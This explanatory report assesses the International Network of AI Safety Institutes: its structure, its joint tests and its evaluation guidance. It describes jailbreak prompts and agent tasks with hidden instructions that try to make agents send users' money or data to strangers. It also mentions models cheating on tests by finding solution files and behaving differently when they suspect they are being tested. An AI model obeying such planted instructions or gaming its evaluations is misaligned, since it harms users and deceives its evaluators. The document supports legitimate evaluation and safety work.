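# The International Network of AI Safety Institutes: its effectiveness and its future

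## What the network is and how it is run

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its founding members were the institutes or offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. As far as its public documents show, the network has no staff, money or legal existence apart from its members. The members do the work, and the UK coordinates it.

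### What a government AI institute does

Britain and the United States launched the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists three functions for them: research on the safety of advanced AI, tests of models in cooperation with the companies that make them, and guidance for the public and private sectors. Governments rarely give all three jobs to one body. According to CSIS, they did so here because AI was moving so fast, with so many questions open, that they needed their own experts for each.

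An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Governments can do more with such findings if they get them early, so institutes seek pre-release access, which means that a developer (a company that trains the most capable models) lets an outside body test a model before the public can use it. AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. The network's founding texts contain nothing about access to models, so each institute must obtain its own.

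CSIS compared the institutes with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly because safety helps sell cars. The comparison is imperfect because the institutes need developers to provide unreleased models, whereas anyone can buy a car to test.

Third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither a model's developer nor a government, also test models. The network now writes its guidance mainly for them.

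The members are set up differently. Britain and the United States built new institutes, while the EU and Singapore gave the job to existing bodies, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. The British institute belongs to the science and technology ministry, and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Only the EU AI Office is also a regulator, responsible for enforcing the EU's AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations argued that the office was not really a safety institute, because the Commission had designed it around the AI Act and added the institute's duties afterwards, and because it still had no head of its safety unit more than 100 days after its launch. Part of that criticism is now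 out of date, since by July 2025 the office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The institutes first cooperated in pairs. In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum on close collaboration between their institutes. Britain also formed partnerships with Canada and France, and the United States began a dialogue with the EU AI Office on joint evaluation tools.

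CSIS saw limits to this. Governments had no common definition of a "frontier" model or a "secure" system, and a company would face extra costs if it had to prove its product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions. A larger group could also divide up research that its members would otherwise duplicate. CSIS also appealed to American self-interest. Shared norms would mostly affect American companies, so the US government stood to gain from being in a group with the EU AI Office while that office was still working out its requirements for developers.

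Ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The signatories declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network and said their cooperation "may include" joint evaluations and data sets, monitoring of AI incidents, shared technical resources, and sharing information about models "as appropriate". CSIS pointed out that they set no specific goals and no mechanism for reaching them.

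Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, announced the launch of the network at the same summit. In September, before the network had met, she and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed that Kenya would be a member, while Germany and Italy, which had both signed in Seoul, would not. CSIS reported the change but gave no reason for it. Of the three large EU economies, only France therefore has its own seat alongside the Commission's.

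The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting on 20–21 November 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). The US institute took the chair. The members' experts attended, along with developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the network.

### What members agreed to

The members' founding text is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). In it they describe the network as "a forum" for technical expertise and choose four areas of work:

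- Research: advance work on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: work towards common best practices, perhaps through joint exercises and by sharing results from members' own evaluations.
- Guidance: find shared approaches to matters such as the interpretation of test results.
- Inclusion: share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

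Each of the four items begins with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The members also tie the whole list to their existing mandates, so an institute takes on only what its government has already empowered it to do.

The mission statement contains no clause that would give the network legal personality, which is the capacity to sign contracts, hold money or owe duties in its own name. It also lacks the usual treaty provisions, such as ratification or a date of entry into force. It comes from the leadership of the institutes and offices, a lower level than the world leaders who backed the Seoul Statement.

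The network has no budget either. At the launch, the United States announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI systems generate, but none of this money was pooled. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) lists the separate pledges: $3.8 million from the US aid agency, $1.42 million a year from Australia's national science agency, $1.8 million a year from South Korea, and the rest from two philanthropies and a fund that developers and donors support.

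The mission statement has equally little detail on voting, and in practice members seem to proceed without unanimity. The clearest case is the network's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*, which was outlined at the launch, under the American chair. The full version, published in 2025, lists nine members as supporters, all but the United States. It includes the statement that the agenda "is not binding on Network members", who set their own priorities.

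Members have no duty to share information, even about a model that one of them has found to be dangerous. The Seoul signatories listed exchanging information about models as something they might do, and only "as appropriate". The San Francisco text qualifies the sharing of domestic evaluation results in the same two ways. Two members that want a firmer commitment can agree one between themselves. The Canadian and Korean institutes did so in July 2026, twenty months after the network's launch, by signing a memorandum on exchanging information about risks, methods, tools and evaluations (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding to advance AI*, 2026). The memorandum is weak evidence that the network itself was failing to share information, since the institutes were signing such agreements before it existed, but it does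 show that members still find separate agreements worthwhile.

The members may have written rules without publishing them. NIST announced beforehand that the members would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" at their first meeting. The meeting appears to have produced no charter or terms of reference.

The network's loose structure means that no member can hold another to anything, but it also has advantages. The network went from the Seoul statement to its first meeting in San Francisco in six months, and no parliament had to approve anything. The EU's regulator can sit beside an American body whose job is to help industry write voluntary standards. A government can also change its mind about the network's purpose without leaving. In November 2024 the Americans hoped to address "some of the most pressing challenges in AI safety". By February 2026, NIST's *International Network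 for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) listed the aims of American participation as technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. A treaty body might have lost a member over a shift like that.

### How the work gets done

Since its launch, the network has met alongside events organised by others. ICML and NeurIPS, in the table below, are large academic conferences on machine learning.

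| Date | Place | Alongside |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | The network's own launch meeting |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS |
| February 2026 (as planned) | India | AI Impact Summit |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML |

This saves money and puts the institutes' staff in the same city as the researchers and companies they want to talk to. It also means the members meet as a group for a few days, two or three times a year.

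Between meetings, one or two members lead each piece of work. In its account of the Vancouver meeting, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) reports that Australia and Canada led the research agenda on synthetic content. It also describes a joint test of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), in which Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK led the part on cybersecurity. A member without a large testing staff can use outside organisations. Australia's technical contributions came from a national science agency, a university institute, a non-profit research group and a security company.

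Members agree on methods through discussion. After the San Diego meeting, Britain's AISI published the results in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists the points members agree on and those that remain open. Participants could not agree, for example, on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, so that point was left open. Individual members then wrote papers on some of the open questions. By July 2026, Singapore had published one on how to test whole AI systems and not only the models inside them, Canada one on what evaluators should disclose, and France one on priorities when resources are short. All three appear in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), together with the network's first joint guidance document. Papers by single institutes are quick to produce and don't need other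 members' consent, but it is less clear how far the other nine support them.

The UK has been coordinator since December 2025. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, gives little detail about the job beyond "helping shape efforts" at rigorous measurement. Two months later, AISI committed to leading the drafting of detailed best-practice documents during 2026. It did so, and the joint guidance was ready for the Seoul meeting in July. AISI described the role as the UK's "in 2026", which suggests a term of about a year, but neither the announcement nor AISI's account gives an end date or a way of choosing a successor. The US institute was the "inaugural" chair, which implies that others would follow, but it is unclear what became of that position. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop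 ‘safety’ from name*, reported the British appointment as part of a change of focus. NIST's account from February 2026 credits the American centre with founding the network and hosting the San Diego meeting, but does not mention the coordinator.

The UK government claims only to coordinate the network, which is a lesser role than being its secretariat. A secretariat is a permanent staff that serves a body as a whole rather than one of its members. Ministers do use that word for the UK's role in the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the evidence on AI risks. Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the UK as the report's secretariat in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). British civil servants therefore organise the network, and proposals for permanent staff start from that fact.

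### Membership since the launch

The membership seems not to have changed by late 2026. The UK government listed the ten founders as members in December 2025, AISI and NIST listed the same ten in February 2026, and AISI did so again in July. The ten may not be equally active. The Australian government's list of those present in Vancouver does not include Kenya, though every list of members since then has.

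Germany is the most obvious candidate to join. On 8 June 2026 it formally decided to establish its own institute (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, made the decision, and the new institute's tasks include cooperation with its counterparts abroad and shared standards, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. Britain had already named Germany, with France and Canada, among the "middle powers" it wanted to work with on AI security. Yet Germany was not on the list of members in July, and the network has published no admission procedure, so it is hard to say what a government would have to do to join.

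## What the network has produced

Between its launch in November 2024 and its Seoul meeting in July 2026, the network published three joint tests of AI models and one joint guidance document. It published all three tests in the first eight months, and since then its members have mostly written about how to test.

| Date | What the network did or issued | Type |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Mission statement | Statement |
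| November 2024 | More than $11 million for research on synthetic content | Money pledged |
| November 2024 | Pilot test of one model | Test |
| February 2025 | Test of two models in ten languages, with a part on cybersecurity | Test |
| July 2025 | Test of AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity | Test |
| 2025 | Research agenda on synthetic content | Statement |
| December 2025 | New name, and the UK as coordinator | Statement |
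| February 2026 | Eight points of agreement and five open questions on evaluation | Technical guidance |
| July 2026 | First best-practice document | Technical guidance |
| July 2026 | Papers by individual members on the open questions | Technical guidance |

Most of the statements concern the network's own mission, name and coordination. In Vancouver in July 2025, the members agreed to keep working together on safety research even though their governments' approaches were diverging, according to *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). The research agenda on synthetic content has more substance, but it is not binding.

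### The $11 million

The money announced at the launch was for research on synthetic content. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, described the purpose as safeguarding against fraud and nonconsensual deepfakes in *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

The $11 million for synthetic content can be counted only as a pledge, because it is unclear how much of it the donors have spent. They did not pool the money, so checking would require tracing each donor's grants separately. Neither AISI's February 2026 account of the network's work nor its July account mentions the pledge, but both are about evaluation, so the omission doesn't mean the money went unspent.

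### The pilot test

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test, just before the San Francisco meeting. They tested a single foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) calls the exercise a "proof-of-concept" for international testing.

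The three institutes compared their scores on GSM8K, a public set of school-level maths problems, before and after debugging. A maths test reveals little about whether a model is dangerous, but its questions have clear right answers, so if the institutes get different scores from the same model, the likely cause is a difference in how they set up the test. Governments would need to find and remove such differences before they could rely on one another's results.

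### Two models in ten languages

In February 2025 the members published a much larger exercise, in time for the Paris summit. According to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025), Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot three months earlier, is not among the participants. The participants may also not have shared the work evenly. In a January interview for *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the South Korean institute named only the institutes of the UK, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as carrying out the assessment.

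The members chose Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, and Google's Gemma 2. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the institutes did not have to ask a developer for access.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main part of the test worked. The institutes took about 700 English prompts from three public collections. Some prompts asked for help with violent crime, non-violent crime, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, while others tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking). Human translators and translation software translated the prompts into nine other languages, from French and Japanese to Kiswahili and Telugu, producing over 6,000 new prompts. The Singaporean institute ran the prompts on Moonshot, its open-source testing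 software. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable, then staff at the participating institutes judged the responses in languages they knew.

Safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English, but results in every language were within roughly 10–15% of the English results. Human annotators accepted more than 80% of one model's responses and more than 60% of the other's. Of the five categories, protection was weakest against jailbreaking and strongest for intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions. The AI judge was useful for a first pass, but Vij and colleagues concluded that people still had to check subtle cases.

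The gap between English and the other languages is small enough that the test's weaknesses matter. The published results come from a single run in each language, most languages had few annotators, and a clumsy translation can change how a model responds. The institutes repeated some runs in English and Japanese and found the results consistent enough. The report names the two models but does not match them to their scores, so nobody can use it to choose between them.

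A separate part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity with over 130,000 prompts and 40 agent tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The multilingual part has attracted more attention outside the network. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites it in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

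*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation projects in Africa, classifies the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and the study found no record that it had a right to repeat the evaluation. The Kiswahili results were interesting, with the two models' scores differing by up to 31 percentage points, but they were based on a list of harms that others had defined. The criticism seems fair as a description of who controlled the test, though it also applies to some extent to other participants. Singapore ran the prompts in every language and led the analysis, and only Australia and Japan also ran part of the test independently. However, the members discussed the categories of harm together.

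### The test of AI agents

The same nine members, again without the United States, published their test of AI agents on 17 July 2025, during the Vancouver meeting. Kenya played a larger part this time, writing ten of the fraud tasks and the software tools for them.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report the results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for reading files or sending messages. There were 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and they came in three kinds:

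- Malicious requests, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
- Harmless requests with a trap. A file might contain a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger, and the agent should ignore it.
- Harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly. One example is posting a set of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave the password out or ask the user what to do.

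The institutes tested two unnamed models. The larger one, which was not open-weight, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller, open-weight model passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. English had a slight advantage overall, but none for the smaller model. In the multilingual exercise, where the models only had to answer questions, the best results had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so Seah and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that these tasks were harder, but do not use it to measure how much harder.

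A low pass rate reflects a mixture of unsafe behaviour, excessive caution and incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, on the third kind of task, could not operate the tools. A model that failed 77% of its tasks therefore did not behave dangerously in 77% of them. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution, sometimes because of faults in the tools. The test was also so small that two percentage points amount to about three tasks, and each result comes from a single run.

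The findings on automatic grading may be more useful. Two other AI models graded the agents, and the institutes compared their grades with human annotators' grades. One AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an evaluator who relies on an AI judge is likely to make more mistakes in languages like these.

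France and South Korea also ran their own variations. The Korean institute found that changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, made no significant difference to safety. Larger models generally passed more tasks than smaller ones, though one large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud, and the institute could not establish why. France tried a simpler set of instructions for the AI judge. The results are modest, but they show members checking parts of one another's method, which a single institute could not have done alone.

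Seah and colleagues write that the main aim, both here and in the cybersecurity strand, was to learn how to test agents, and that the scores were secondary. Much of what they learned is practical. For example, translating a tool's code is harder than translating a question, because a name that changes in the task must also change in the tool.

### The points of agreement and the open questions

After July 2025 the network turned to guidance. The eight points of agreement from San Diego, which AISI published in February 2026, are hard to dispute. Under these points, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they begin, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should check the quality of their work even when money is short, state how uncertain their results are, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. They should also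 match a model's settings to the purpose of the test, report each evaluation separately, and consider other languages and cultures.

Members and industry representatives left five questions open. One is whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. The others are what evaluators should put first when resources are short, what they should keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete AI system and not just the model inside it.

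The United States strongly influenced this work. According to NIST (2026), the agreement reflected much of the American centre's ongoing work, including its draft guidance on automated tests. NIST had an interest in saying so, but the network's next document supports the claim.

### The first best-practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) was ready for the Seoul meeting in July. It is for third-party evaluators, including organisations new to the work, and covers automated evaluation, in which software, often another AI model, grades the tested model's answers. The network chose this subject because new evaluators are likely to start with such tests.

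The advice follows the order in which an evaluator would work. AISI divides it into four parts.

#### Objectives and benchmarks

An evaluator should first establish why the test is needed and then define exactly what it measures. A set of exam questions, for example, may not capture an abstract idea such as "mathematical reasoning". The evaluator can then look for a suitable benchmark, a ready-made set of test questions. Some benchmarks no longer separate the best models, which all score highly on them. Others may have leaked into the models' training data, so that a good score partly reflects memory.

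#### Comparability

The document separates how a model produces its answers from how an evaluator grades them. It recommends always grading every model in the same way, but it allows the prompts to differ. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, and a poor result would then be weak evidence of what the second model can do. How far to standardise the prompts depends on the purpose of the test. This is sensible advice, but published scores remain hard to compare, because one evaluator may have put more effort than another into finding a good prompt.

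#### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools and computing budget. The document's most specific instruction is to divide the questions into three sets. The evaluator explores with perhaps two to five questions, uses 70–80% of the total to adjust prompts and settings, and holds back the remaining 20–30% for the final test. Tuning and testing on the same questions may produce prompts that fit those particular questions and overstate the model's ability. The document calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

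With this split, only 40 to 60 questions on a 200-question benchmark would count towards the final score, which would make the score imprecise. The document describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions usually matters more.

Evaluators should also record every setting that could affect the result, including the model's reasoning effort (how much it works through a problem before answering), the company that hosts it, and whether its safeguards were on.

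#### Running and logging tests

Evaluators should start with small runs to catch mistakes before larger ones. They should keep full logs as well as average scores, with enough detail for someone else to reconstruct what happened, including the versions of the model and test code.

The section on debugging covers ways a test can go wrong unnoticed. A model may cheat by searching for the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. It may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests it is being tested. A hosting company may be running a weakened version of the model. The remedies are mostly simple, such as cutting off internet access, reading transcripts and comparing results with those the developer has published. The document also tells evaluators to check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts against human ones, a precaution supported by the results of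 both larger joint tests.

#### What it adds to the American guidance

NIST AI 800-2 is the American centre's draft guidance on automated tests of language models. The network presents *Best Practice* as a complement to it, with more specific advice for third-party evaluators, particularly on elicitation. But *Best Practice* relies mainly on 800-2 and repeatedly refers readers to it for more detail on choosing benchmarks, elicitation, model settings, scoring and writing code. It also uses other members' work. Its three-way split draws on the UK institute's approach to elicitation, and it recommends British and Singaporean testing software and cites Singapore's guide to testing applications. The United States was not listed as a participant in the two larger joint tests, but it has probably shaped the network's written guidance more than any other member.

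The document does not cover how to build new tests. It also leaves out tests of agents, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards), tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model makes people, including amateurs, better at harmful tasks such as making a weapon. Many of its practices would also help in testing agents, and the network may cover the missing subjects later. For now, it offers the least guidance on the security risks that most concern governments.

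The need to start somewhere is a weaker explanation for another omission, the interpretation of test results. The members planned in their mission statement to find shared approaches to it, but their first guidance document, twenty months later, excludes interpretation from its scope. The document explains how to produce a reliable score but gives no pass mark or guidance on which scores should cause concern.

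### The companion papers

Individual members addressed several of the open questions in their own papers. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people usually use applications rather than bare models. The weakness that leads a model to invent a historical fact may lead a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy, and an agent may then pay the wrong refund. High scores on public benchmarks therefore do not guarantee that a product is safe.

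The Singaporean institute advises evaluators to reproduce the real conditions of use, including the application's filters, memory and connected tools, and to examine how an agent reached its result as well as the result itself. Its paper also partly addresses how to interpret results, a question the joint document avoids. It suggests specifying failures that are unacceptable however well a system performs overall. Where no absolute standard exists, evaluators can compare a system with its previous version, a similar product or a human. The paper acknowledges that results so closely tied to one product are hard to compare with those for any other.

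The Canadian institute recommends openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada). It says evaluators should disclose their purpose, methods, model settings and any ties to the developer. They should also nearly always report a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the test were repeated with similar questions. In the paper's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers is not clearly better. Few of the differences in the network's own tests would look clear by that standard.

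The Canadian institute makes exceptions for material that could help an attacker, such as questions about weapons or successful jailbreaking methods, and for test questions that developers could use in training. It suggests that evaluators could send jailbreaking methods securely to trusted parties, including the network's members, and that members could keep some test questions secret to check whether models have memorised the public ones. Both would give the network practical work that private evaluators cannot easily do, but the paper does not describe any existing arrangement for either.

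France's institute, INESIA, wrote about evaluators with limited time, money and access. According to AISI's summary, its main advice is to work backwards from the decision, asking who will make it and what result would change it. INESIA also advises evaluators to begin with light tests and go further only if these find something. This answers, at least in outline, a question that the joint document twice leaves open. The Canadian paper also lists a contribution by the EU AI Office's safety unit, which AISI's summary does not mention.

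### What is missing

The network has not presented any of its three published exercises as a test of an unreleased model. The multilingual exercise used models that anyone could download, and the report on agents does not indicate that its two unnamed models were unreleased. Members may have tested a leading model together before its release without announcing it. The published exercises have given members practice in testing together, but have not shown that they could do it in the weeks before an important release, when a developer can still change the model.

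The network has also not published a series of results that would show whether models are becoming safer. Each exercise used different models and tasks, and AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no new joint test. Some of this work may now happen in smaller groups, as the Singaporean and Korean institutes have run an exercise on agents between themselves. After Seoul, the members said they planned to agree on further best practices, especially for agents.

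## Whether anyone uses the network's work

The network's tests and documents are outputs, which anyone can count. An outcome is a change in what somebody does because of an output. An effect on risk means that harm from AI has become less likely or less severe.

The July 2026 guidance, for example, advises evaluators to check an AI judge's verdicts against human ones. This advice is an output, and the outcome would be an evaluator starting to make the check after reading it. An evaluation report that credited the guidance, or a contract or technical standard that required the check, would be evidence of that outcome, especially if the evaluator's earlier reports described a different practice. To show an effect on risk, someone would have to find a case in which the check exposed dangerous answers and the developer then fixed the model, which it probably would not have done otherwise.

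There seems to be no public evidence of that last kind for the network. There is some evidence of outcomes, but most concerns individual members' work.

### The tasks analysts set in 2024

The network can also be judged by what informed outsiders hoped it would do. Before its first meeting, CSIS advised members to publish their goals, set a research agenda, meet about every six months and work towards common testing methods. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also called for formal channels for sharing information and for members to agree on what belongs in a safety framework. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable.

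*Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI website based on a report by the non-profit The Future Society, made the more ambitious proposal that the institutes respond jointly to AI incidents and recognise each other's evaluations, so that a model tested by one institute would not need the same test from nine others. The Centre for Future Generations noted that governments and companies had agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities pose "severe risks", and were due to confirm them at the Paris summit in February 2025.

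In the table, "not done" means that the network does not appear to have published or announced anything of the kind. Members may have private arrangements, particularly for sharing information.

| Task | Proposed by | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the network's goals | CSIS | Done | Mission statement, November 2024 |
| Meet about every six months | CSIS | Done | Two or three meetings a year |
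| Run joint tests | *Safer together* | Done | Three exercises by July 2025 |
| Set a research agenda | CSIS | Partly done | Agenda on synthetic content only |
| Agree on testing methods | CSIS; Adan and colleagues | Partly done | Eight general points; guidance on automated tests |
| Specialise by expertise | *Safer together* | Partly done | Members lead different parts of tests and write separate papers |
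| Decide what information to share | Adan and colleagues | Partly done | Canadian paper on disclosure, but no joint position |
| Create formal channels for sharing it | Adan and colleagues | Not done | Members still make agreements in pairs |
| Prepare a joint response to incidents | *Safer together* | Not done | No published protocol |
| Recognise one another's evaluations | *Safer together* | Not done | No published arrangement |
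| Agree on the content of safety frameworks | Adan and colleagues | Not done | Joint guidance covers only testing |
| Set shared risk thresholds | Centre for Future Generations | Not done | Joint guidance excludes the interpretation of results |

The network has mostly finished the tasks that left each member free to decide for itself what to do afterwards. Mutual recognition and a joint response to incidents would instead require a government to rely on another country's findings or act on its warning.

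There are good reasons to be cautious about sharing. Adan and colleagues warned that developers might refuse voluntary tests if they knew the results would be shared, and that governments would hesitate to pass on findings about cyberattacks. CSIS thought that some institutes might also face legal limits on sharing. These obstacles explain the lack of progress and make it unlikely that time alone will bring any.

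The subjects that the 2026 guidance leaves out include red-teaming, which CSIS gave as its example of a testing method that all members should at least understand in the same way. But members have now agreed on a fairly detailed text about automated tests, which is more than they had in 2024.

The missing thresholds are weaker evidence against the network, because governments and companies promised them and analysts disagreed about who should set them. The Centre for Future Generations saw them as a common deadline for all the institutes, while Adan and colleagues thought the acceptable level of risk was a question of values, best settled outside the network.

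### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was probably the network's best early chance to influence rules. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSIS noted in 2024 that the EU AI Office had to finish the code by 2 May 2025 and might draw on the network's work if that work was mature enough. The drafters' early principles included taking account of standards or metrics from AI safety institutes.

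The final code came out on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025), reproduces its ten commitments on safety and security. The European Commission describes these as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. None of the ten mentions the network. Developers promise to specify criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, notify the AI Office of their safety frameworks, send it reports on their models and tell it about serious incidents. The code therefore does, for its signatories, some of what analysts had hoped the network would do for everyone.

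The network was too late to contribute much to the code. When the code came out on 10 July 2025, the network had published its pilot and its test in ten languages, but its test of agents came out a week after the code, and its first joint guidance a year after the code. Individual institutes may have influenced the drafters in other ways, and the AI Office was a member of the network throughout.

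By 2026 the code was influencing the network instead. The network's joint guidance, *Best Practice*, cites the code's requirement that evaluations be reproducible and valid, both within the test and in real-world conditions. The guidance could still be useful to the AI Office, whose staff have to judge the quality of the evaluations that developers report. If the office used it this way, the network's work would have legal consequences.

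### Standards, system cards and citations

The United States is developing standards for testing AI systems through its own national process. NIST announced in May 2026 that its AI consortium, founded with more than 280 organisations, would write "zero drafts" of these standards, which are preliminary texts to submit to the private bodies that set standards. Some ideas in them may match the network's guidance, but it would be hard to credit the network, because its guidance relies heavily on NIST's earlier draft and the same ideas could have reached a standards body without it.

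A system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks, would be good evidence of use if it described a test as following the network's guidance. But developers make their access agreements with individual institutes, so they are more likely to credit the British or American institute than the network, even where colleagues abroad helped improve the method.

The Frontier Model Forum's citation of the multilingual exercise is the clearest sign of outside interest in the joint tests. The forum's members are developers, so the right people have at least noticed the work, but the citation does not show that any of them changed a test because of it.

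More surprisingly, the network's own guidance makes little visible use of the joint tests. Its bibliography has 27 entries, including papers by academics, NIST, the UK institute and the American evaluator METR, but it lists none of the network's three exercises. Leaving out the agent test is understandable because the guidance doesn't cover agents. The omission of the multilingual exercise is harder to explain, since that exercise compared AI and human graders and the guidance discusses AI graders at length. The staff who ran the exercises may well have passed on what they learned in conversation, but the guidance doesn't mention that the network had run any tests.

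It is too early to expect much use of the guidance itself. By early December 2026 it had been available to evaluators for only about five months, and any who changed their methods in response might not yet have published a report.

### The spread of Inspect

Evidence of use is much better for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for building and running tests. The institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that more than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. A companion collection offers over 200 ready-made evaluations.

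Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial and now builds all its new evaluations on it. The stated reason was that Inspect already had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect too. Both examples come from the UK institute's own account, but Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* confirms the first. Apollo expected the benefits to grow as more organisations used the same framework, partly because they could exchange tests more easily.

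Other governments also use the software. The AI Security Institute mentions "other government institutions" without naming them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes have adopted it, as have independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Two institutes that run the same code on the same model with the same settings should get similar scores, so sharing software removes one source of the differences that the network's pilot test was meant to find.

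The network deserves only a small part of the credit for this success. The UK institute released Inspect in May 2024, six months before the network's launch, and anyone could download it. The network has since given it some publicity. Its guidance recommends Inspect alongside Singapore's Moonshot, and members presented their tools to one another in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI. These included the UK institute's new Engineering Playbook, which explains the infrastructure around Inspect, such as secure places to run untrusted code. An organisation could use the playbook as a plan for building its own institute, and newer institutes might well find it more useful than another statement of principles.

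### What members do alone or in pairs

The best-known government tests of leading models have come from single institutes, such as the British test of Claude Mythos, or from Britain and the United States working together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. If developers fixed them, this work has probably done more to reduce risk than anything the network has published. Some developers told the Centre for Future Generations in 2024 that they had chosen to work with the British institute because its work was the best.

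Even the network's work on languages had a national precedent. *Safer together* notes that Singapore's digital regulator and a related foundation had worked with Anthropic on red-teaming in different languages and cultures before the San Francisco meeting.

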